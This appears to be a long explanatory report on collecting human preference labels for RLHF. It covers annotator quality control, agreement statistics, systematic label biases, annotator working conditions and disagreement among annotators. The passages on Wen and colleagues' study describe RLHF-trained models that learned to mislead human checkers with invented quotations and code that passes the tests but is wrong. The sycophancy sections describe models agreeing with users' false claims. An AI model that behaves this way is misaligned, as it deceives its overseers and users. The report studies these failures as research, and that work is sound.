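Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says the company separates chats from users' identifiers before any review, filters sensitive data and limits access to a small number of staff involved in training. Its opt-out also applies further back in time than OpenAI's. In *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic promises that when a user switches training off, it will leave previously stored chats out of future training runs, though it cannot remove them from models it has already trained. If its safety software flags a chat, Anthropic may still use that chat to improve its safety systems.

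Other companies' rules differ. Google tells Gemini users that people may review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, but lets them see some of it on projects to personalise its AI.

### Quality control

To decide which annotators to trust, developers usually start with a qualification test, in which applicants label examples that the developers' own staff have already judged. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels and graded answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts.

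A new group of annotators needs practice. Lambert describes a typical contract in which labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and the vendor use the first weeks to adjust the instructions, and hope the labels will improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

During the work, the developer mixes in questions that have known answers but look like any others. Suppose each annotator gets 20 of them, all two-way choices, and must answer at least 15 correctly. Someone clicking at random has about a 2% chance of passing. An annotator who is right 85% of the time has about a 93% chance, so the test would also fail about one in 15 such annotators. Developers can write known answers only for clear cases, so a good score is little evidence of an annotator's judgement on close ones.

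For close cases, the developer can collect several labels for the same pair. Imagine that every pair has one correct answer, that annotators make independent mistakes and that each is right a proportion a of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If they agree 73% of the time, a is about 84%. The majority of three such annotators would be right 93% of the time. But three labels cost three times as much as one, and the same money would cover three times as many pairs. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had only one annotator label most comparisons, to save money. Voting also does less when people disagree because their tastes differ. (Meta's comparison of single labels with unanimous ones comes in a later section.)

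When the labels for a pair conflict, a senior reviewer can adjudicate by reading the annotators' reasons and deciding between them. The reviewer may find that one annotator missed a line of the prompt, or that the guidelines do not cover the case and the developer should amend them. If both labels are reasonable, choosing one would hide a real disagreement, which the developer may do better to record.

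Senior reviewers also spot-check finished work, including for text that annotators had an AI write. Contractors have lost their jobs for doing this. The reviewers need checking too, because one who misunderstands the guidelines could spread the mistake to the whole team by changing correct labels. One method is to have two reviewers check the same sample without seeing each other's decisions.

### Measuring agreement

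If two annotators chose at random between A and B, they would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both annotators choose A half the time, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With 73% raw agreement, kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46, which is a little under half of the possible improvement over chance.

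Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare labels. Suppose two annotators each flag 5 answers out of 100 as violent, with only 1 in common. They agree on that answer and on the 91 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 92%. Chance alone would give 90.5%, because both leave most answers unflagged. Kappa is only 0.16, and a developer who looked only at raw agreement would miss how little the two agree about which answers are violent.

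On a seven-point scale, ordinary kappa treats ratings of 5 and 6 as a complete disagreement, just like 1 and 7. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. With the common squared weights, a gap between 5 and 6 counts 1/36 as much as one between 1 and 7. Weighted kappa can therefore be much higher than ordinary kappa for the same ratings, and neither is directly comparable with raw agreement on pairs. Agreement also looks better if the developer has already thrown out the items on which annotators differed most.

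The best-known published agreement rates are several years old. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the annotators who labelled their training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group about 77%. If annotators choose each of two options equally often, those rates correspond to kappas of 0.46 and 0.54. In the 2020 summarisation project, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Careless annotators cannot explain most of that disagreement, since the researchers who designed the task disagreed about as often. Melo and colleagues gave a range of 60% to 75% in 2024, which corresponds to kappas between 0.2 and 0.5 under the same assumption.

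InstructGPT's reward models matched an annotator's choice about 72% of the time, roughly as often as another annotator did. Even a better model would be hard-pressed to score higher against single labels.

Evidence about current systems is scarce. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the least transparent parts of the process. He names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preferences. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has published all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

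### How a changed guideline changes the model

High agreement shows that annotators apply the guidelines in the same way, not that the guidelines are good. If a developer changes the guidelines, an annotator who follows them carefully may have to reverse her choice.

In an invented example, the tenant adds that he feels stupid for trusting his landlord. Annotators compare two replies that give the same advice, but one opens with "I know what that's like" and the other with "That sounds frustrating." Under the first version of the guidelines, annotators are supposed to prefer the warmer reply, and 80% of them choose "I know what that's like." The developer then adds a rule against claiming human experiences, like the one in Project Lily, and the share choosing that reply falls to 20%.

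Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that annotators choose one over the other. The old labels imply a gap of log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4 points, in favour of "I know what that's like." The new ones imply an equal gap in the other direction. A policy trained against the first reward model would claim shared experience more often, and one trained against the second would do so less often.

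If the developer trains on equal numbers of old and new labels, each reply wins half the time and the gap is zero. The reward model would then give the policy no reason to change its opening, even though nearly all the annotators may have followed their instructions. A similar split can occur without any change to the guidelines if the guidelines call for warmth in one place and forbid personal claims in another without ranking the two rules. Each annotator then has to decide which rule matters more.

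To prevent this, the developer can record which version of the guidelines was used for each label, and relabel or drop the older pairs that the new rule affects. The developer also needs to update the questions with known answers. Otherwise, the annotators who adopt the new rule first will score lower on quality checks.

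## Errors and biases in human labels

Annotators who follow clear guidelines and pass every quality check still make mistakes. Some mistakes are random, as when an annotator skips a line and picks the worse answer. The next annotator is just as likely to err in the other direction. Other mistakes are systematic, meaning that most annotators make the same one. Collecting more labels helps with random errors but can make systematic ones worse.

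### Random and systematic error

Suppose 80% of careful annotators would prefer answer A, which asks the tenant where he lives, to answer B, which confidently gives an unreliable deadline. Now suppose a fifth of all labels come from people clicking at random. A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%, and the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, though A still gets the higher reward. Collecting more labels at the same error rate reduces the standard error of the 74% estimate, from 4.4 percentage points with 100 labels to 0.4 with 10,000, but does not restore the original gap.

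Suppose instead that 60% of annotators prefer B because it sounds confident. A single label is then wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three annotators 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Paying for more annotators therefore makes the wrong answer more likely. Agreement scores don't reveal the problem, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with one another.

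### Length and formatting

Annotators tend to favour longer answers, as the 2020 summarisation project found, and a policy can exploit this preference. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model fitted to upvotes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The policy learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

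The usual remedy is length control. The developer adds a term for length to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimates its weight, λ, from the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(q(A) − q(B) + λ(length of A − length of B))

Here q is the part of the score that length does not explain. Suppose A is 200 words longer than B and wins 65% of the time, which is a score gap of 0.62. If λ is 0.2 per hundred words, length accounts for 0.40 of the gap. With only the remaining 0.22, A would be predicted to win 55% of the time against an equally long B. The developer then trains the policy on q alone. Similar terms can count bullet points, headings or bold type.

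The correction can overshoot because the formula treats useful content that makes an answer longer, such as the address of the tenant's local advice service, the same as padding. Pairs of answers with the same content at different lengths give a cleaner estimate of λ, but someone has to write them.

### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors from annotators. The researchers gave several models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and collected 1,500 outputs, including product descriptions and news summaries. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive each output was. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

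The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive text. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, partly because cautious answers were shorter and claimed less, but the crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious outputs. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, which doesn't show which one affects the other, since good answers may also sound more assured. However, the comparison with the researchers' own checks suggests that tone distorts judgements of fact.

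Asking annotators to rate accuracy separately, as a rubric does, is only a partial fix. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators marked these answers as less factual, even though an off-topic answer can be accurate and the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then influences how they rate each criterion.

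A better remedy is to have experts check the facts and give them enough time to do it. This is expensive. If each pair takes twenty minutes instead of two, the same team checks a tenth as many, so a developer would probably reserve expert checks for medicine, law and other subjects where a confidently stated mistake does the most damage.

### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence that annotators reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness data that Anthropic had collected for its early models. GPT-4 compared them on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature influenced the annotator's choice. No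 single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one. Annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. On the hardest group, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they erred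 because they could not tell which answer was right, not because they were flattered.

Agreeing with the user is often correct. A tenant who says that his landlord needs a reason to keep the deposit may well be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore separated claims that deserve agreement from claims that don't. They used an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user in three datasets of human preferences. In checks, the grader matched people's judgements about 92% of the time. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

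| Claims in the prompt | Anthropic's early data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. But Arena voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly penalised them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference depends partly on whom a developer asks and how. Some of the difference may also be unrelated to agreement, because their gaps don't control for other qualities of the answers,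 which Sharma and colleagues' regression tried to do. Anthropic's labels date from 2022, although the analysis is new.

Even when most labels are sound, an unbalanced mix of prompts can bias the reward model. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time in 1,000 pairs where the user is right, and 40% of the time in 200 pairs where the user is wrong. Most of their choices are sensible in both groups, yet the agreeing answer is chosen in 73% of all pairs. A reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones then learns to score agreeing answers 1.0 higher. If the developer counts each of the 200 pairs five times, the agreeing answer's share drops to 60% and the gap in scores falls to 0.4. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend such rebalancing, along with more representative pools of annotators. Rebalancing reduces the bias toward agreement, but the reward model still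 has to learn which claims are false.

Replacing human labelers with an AI judge can reintroduce the same bias through the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using judges whose criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. The team had chosen values likely to have this effect. Values drawn at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

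### Familiar text and the loss of variety

People also like text that resembles what they have read before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is one reason why trained chatbots keep telling the same few jokes. They measured how familiar a text is by the probability that a pretrained model gives to it. Their formula for the reward that people's labels imply is, leaving out a noise term:

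r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_base(y | x)

The first term is the real quality of answer y to prompt x, and π_base is the pretrained model's probability for it. If α is above zero, annotators give extra credit for familiarity. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs from Nvidia's HelpSteer data in which annotators had rated both answers equally correct. The more probable answer tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which of two pretrained models supplied the probabilities. However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and predictable text may also be clearer, in which case part of α is a reasonable preference.

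If the developer trains the policy on this reward, with a KL penalty of strength β that holds it close to the pretrained model, the best possible policy is:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose three jokes are equally funny and the pretrained model produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Without the bias, γ is 1 and those shares stay the same. If α equals β, γ is 2 and training squares each share and rescales the results to 78%, 20% and 2%. If α is three times β, the most common joke gets 94%. A small preference in the labels can therefore remove most of the variety when the penalty is weak. More labels don't help, because the reward model is accurately learning what annotators like. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point.

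It is less certain how much of the repetition in real chatbots comes from this bias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews two findings that point to different stages of training. Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation then reduced it, which fits Zhang and colleagues' account. Hamilton and Mimno instead traced one cliché, stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Not every model loses variety, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models were more varied than the text they were meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning could correct either too little or too much variety.

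Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes the prompt rather than the labels. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with its probability. *Verbalized Sampling*, which tested models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that this made creative writing outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. A plainer request may work as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers to a question. On simple questions with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the original version of Zhang and colleagues' prompt covered 78% of the possibilities, while the plain request covered 93%.

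### When annotators cannot check the answer

The biases described so far distort judgements that a careful person could often get right, but Wen and colleagues studied what happens when checking is hard. In one task, a small model (Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters) picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained two versions of it with RLHF, one using a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, made without a time limit, and the other using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In a programming task, a different model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the quick tests that people tend to write.

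The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages, at three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. These time limits applied only to the evaluation, and none of the models trained on these judgements. The table gives the results of training in percentages.

| Training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After |
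|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Two simple programming tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, but the trained models had become better at making wrong answers look right. They invented more convincing quotations and statistics, contradicted themselves less, and wrote tangled programs that passed all the students' tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

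Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the passage task, the reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only the opening, which in 86% to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. Training could therefore make its answers more persuasive but not more accurate. Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Arena votes, this time with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it.

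This badly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. But the critics repeated only one of the three versions and did not rerun the human evaluation. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on users' feedback has had this effect in released products (a later section covers GPT-4o). The faulty set-up also resembles a real situation, because a reward model that can't see the passage is in much the same position as an annotator who does not know the tenant's country and has no time to look up the law. Such a judge gives no extra credit for a correct answer but might give it for an invented statute. When both the model and its judge could see the evidence, the model could get a high score more easily by answering honestly.

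In AI-assisted critique, a second language model reads the answer and points out possible faults to the annotator. An annotator who is told that the thirty-day deadline applies only in some places can check that one claim instead of the whole answer. Critique should therefore help annotators catch mistakes they can confirm once they know where to look. It is less clear whether critique helps with mistakes that training has made harder to notice. Wen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most research on such aids, including critique and debate between models, had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that misses the same errors as the annotator could make matters worse, because the annotator would trust the answer more after the critic found no fault.

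A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Annotators who use AI or choose badly on purpose

A label that a developer buys as human judgement may come from a chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. Using the workers' keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, and the researchers were unsure whether the estimate would apply to other tasks.

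A more recent report, Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, 22 September 2026), draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of them said that people had lost their positions for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP." Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

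Annotators who use a chatbot to choose their labels do more damage than those who click at random, because the chatbot's errors are systematic. If two of three annotators paste the same pair of outputs into the same chatbot, its answer becomes the majority vote. The quality figures would look excellent because the two annotators would nearly always agree. The developer would also be paying human rates for labels that carry the chatbot's biases.

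Reviewers have to spot AI-written work themselves. The instructions that Cox obtained ban AI detection tools as unreliable, and reviewers may not use AI either, even for grammar or translation. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast, and judge the overall pattern. The instructions also forbid them to tell annotators what made them suspicious, so that cheats don't learn to hide it. This secrecy also makes it hard for an honest annotator who writes quickly and often uses dashes to contest an accusation.

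Removing labels is safest when the reason is how the annotator worked, such as submitting a rating too quickly to have read both answers. Removing labels because they disagree with the majority is riskier. If 60% of annotators believe the wrong deadline in answer B, a filter that discards minority labels removes the labels of everyone who noticed the mistake.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. IBTimes Australia, in *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, quotes the same person as doubting that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were also rating. The arithmetic supports that doubt. If annotators prefer answer A 80% of the time and one label in a hundred comes from someone who reverses the choice, A's share falls only to 79.4%. This calculation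 does not cover coordinated attackers who all target one topic, whom a later section discusses. All four contractors spoke anonymously, and neither their accounts nor the documents measure harm to any model.

### Pay, time limits and turnover

Working conditions could explain some of these errors. An annotator who earns a fixed sum per task loses money by checking a deadline, and one with a strict time limit may not have time to. When experienced annotators leave, their replacements have to learn the guidelines.

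The Communications Workers of America published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, with 15 interviews. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. The union has an interest in these results because it organises data workers and campaigns for their right to bargain. The survey relied on workers' own reports and did not check their labels for errors.

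Specialists earn more, but their work can be just as insecure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more. In the essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but reviewing other people's problems, which made up half the tasks, paid $25. The platform paid nothing for problems the model solved quickly, because it judged them too easy. It closed his account without explaining what he had done wrong. This is one person's story, but the payment rule could plausibly affect the data, because a writer who is paid only when the model struggles has a reason to submit confusing problems as well as difficult ones.

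The measured evidence from the experiments described above suggests that better conditions would not be enough. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers rated an answer to the wrong prompt below its rival more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention, but an assertive tone still misled them. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $3 for each correct judgement of an answer about a passage and $1.50 for each wrong one. When the answers came from a model that had been through RLHF, the evaluators used their full three minutes and made more mistakes than before. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read.

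## When annotators disagree: whose preferences the model learns

Two annotators can read the same pair of answers carefully, follow the same guidelines and still choose differently. If neither has made a mistake, a quality check has nothing to correct. But a reward model gives each answer a single score, so its ranking of the pair can match at most one annotator's choice.

### Why annotators disagree

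Annotators may disagree because one of them was careless, because the prompt leaves open what the user wants, or because they want different things. Developers can partly tell these causes apart by asking again. A careless annotator will often change her choice when she sees the same pair a second time. If the prompt was vague, adding the missing detail should bring the annotators closer to agreement. If they differ in taste or values, the disagreement should remain after both tests.

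Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, read the disputed pairs themselves. They used the datasets MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and Nvidia's HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators split over which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where everyone saw at most a slight difference. The researchers identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 split pairs in each dataset. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

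| Apparent cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns about the request | 16% | 0% |
| Limits on what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
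| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference, not annotator error. Their method favours that conclusion. None of the ten causes they list is annotator carelessness, and someone who looks for a sensible reason behind a split will often find one, even if one label was a random click. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. Still, annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, which near-ties can't explain.

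A vague prompt can have two right answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes a case where "1957" and "1963" are both acceptable, depending on how the prompt is read, but a procedure that picks one winner rewards only "1957". A model could ask the user which reading is right, as answer A does when it asks where the tenant lives. AI judges tend to give such questions lower scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a judge on vague prompts, and it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.94 to answers that asked for clarification.

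### What one reward model does with a divided population

Some users who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" want a reply that speaks to their faith, and others want a secular one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives this example. Suppose reply A is secular, reply B offers practical comfort with a sentence about faith, and reply C is religious throughout. In an invented population, 55% of people rank them A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of people who prefer each reply to each of the others.

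| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (secular) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B (some of both) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C (religious) | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

Reply A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, but B has the most total wins because it beats C unanimously. If the developer collects equal numbers of labels on the three pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry formula, the best fit puts B about 0.5 points above A and 1.5 above C. The reward model then predicts that 63% of people would choose B over A, when only 45% would. One score per reply cannot reproduce all three results, and B's win over C raises its score above A's.

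Ranking options by total wins is the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry fit always ranks answers this way if the developer has unlimited labels, samples pairs evenly and lets each answer have its own score. At the best fit, every answer a satisfies

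Σ_b sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

where the sums run over all the answers b. The right-hand side is a's total of wins. The left-hand side rises with r(a), so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. The equation itself goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats reward modelling as a form of voting.

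Small choices by the developer can change the winner. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, and Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. Under that rule, A comes first. A also wins if C never enters the pool, because B then loses its easy victories. Near-duplicates matter for the same reason, since ten versions of one reply give its rivals ten chances to win or lose. The survey describes a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but somebody has to define how close two answers must be to count as the same.

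The Borda count also rewards insincere labels. If the 55% pretend to like C more than B, B's total falls to 0.90, against 1.10 for A and 1.00 for C, so their favourite, A, wins. A paid annotator has little reason to try this, but an organised group of users might.

Real reward models don't behave as the theorem predicts because all their scores depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested trained reward models and found that they favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators had split as when they had agreed. Training on every individual label rather than the majority's choice did not fix this. Similarly, an AI judge tested on MultiPref picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators had split and 73.1% of pairs where they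 had agreed.

### When the compromise hides a harm

Choosing B for the grieving user is reasonable, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% rank A last. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a known failing of the Borda count is that it can pass over an option that beats every other head to head. Here, though, passing over A spares nearly half the population a reply they would dislike. Over many prompts, this method may favor bland replies, because an answer that everybody finds acceptable will beat a distinctive one that some people love and others hate.

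The same rule can do harm when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college, trained on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10 units because they learn how to pay for college. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, and the reward model scores the answer without the grant 1.4 points higher.

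The labels don't record how much each choice mattered. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if individual departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition, because the grant matters a great deal to one group and hardly at all to another. They also prove that no method can recover the average benefit in every case from comparisons alone, however many labels it has. Under some assumptions, collecting two comparisons per annotator instead of one would reveal more, and Halpern and colleagues add that the time a person takes to choose gives some information about how strong the preference is. One danger of weighting labels by strength is that people with the most extreme views would have the most influence.

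### Who the annotators are

When labels split 55 to 45, users' preferences may split differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and the public knows little about who works in them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that if those workers do not represent the users, the policy optimises the preferences implied by their pooled labels, not the preferences of society. Older public data is no more representative. For example, Anthropic's early dataset of 169,352 comparisons came from 115 annotators and is entirely in English.

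*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was the first large attempt to record who preferred what. Its 1,500 participants, recruited from 75 countries in 2023, wrote their own prompts and rated up to four answers at a time from a pool of 21 models. Every rating links to a profile of the person who gave it. Two samples of 300 people each matched the British and American censuses on age, gender and ethnicity. But all the participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white and Western.

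Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among model-generated answers curated to express different values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, or personal freedom against economic and physical security. In all five countries preferences centred on the balanced answers, but many people fell clearly on each side, so nationality alone is a poor guide to what someone wants. The 21 models they tested were far more uniform. In English, all of them leaned towards secular reasoning and personal freedom, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards the traditional side. The 41% figure probably understates how satisfied people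 are with existing models, because participants could also choose a standard Llama answer and the analysis excluded those choices.

This uniformity limits what any annotator can express. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers sampled from one model included none on the traditional side or none that put security first. A religious user who wants a traditional answer can't choose one if the model doesn't offer it. When the researchers instead asked the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single request, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Models then trained on these sets to favour a particular value beat their starting versions about 70% to 90% of the time, while those trained on ordinary samples did little better than chance. GPT-4o supplied the labels and judged the results in that test.

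They used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing, which should help researchers tell careless choices from sincere ones.

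Other recent evidence also shows variation, though some of it is easy to overinterpret. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models match public opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile better than in China, India or Indonesia, but it compared opinions, not ratings of answers. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The correlation between individual and overall rankings averaged 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry formula but 0.43 with Elo ratings. The two methods scored the same votes so differently that much of the apparent disagreement is probably noise from having few votes per person.

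### Predicting the spread of opinion

One remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each answer an average μ and a spread σ, so that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose two answers both average 1, but one has a spread of 0.2 and the other a spread of 2. An ordinary reward model would call them equal. A cautious developer can score each answer by the bottom 1% of its range instead, which gives 0.5 for the first and −3.7 for the second.

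They tried this on Anthropic's early data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but gave the reward model no label showing which criterion each annotator had used. The test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the jailbreaks. A version that predicts a probability for each of several score levels, used with the bottom-1% rule, did so for 13.4%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these scores, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

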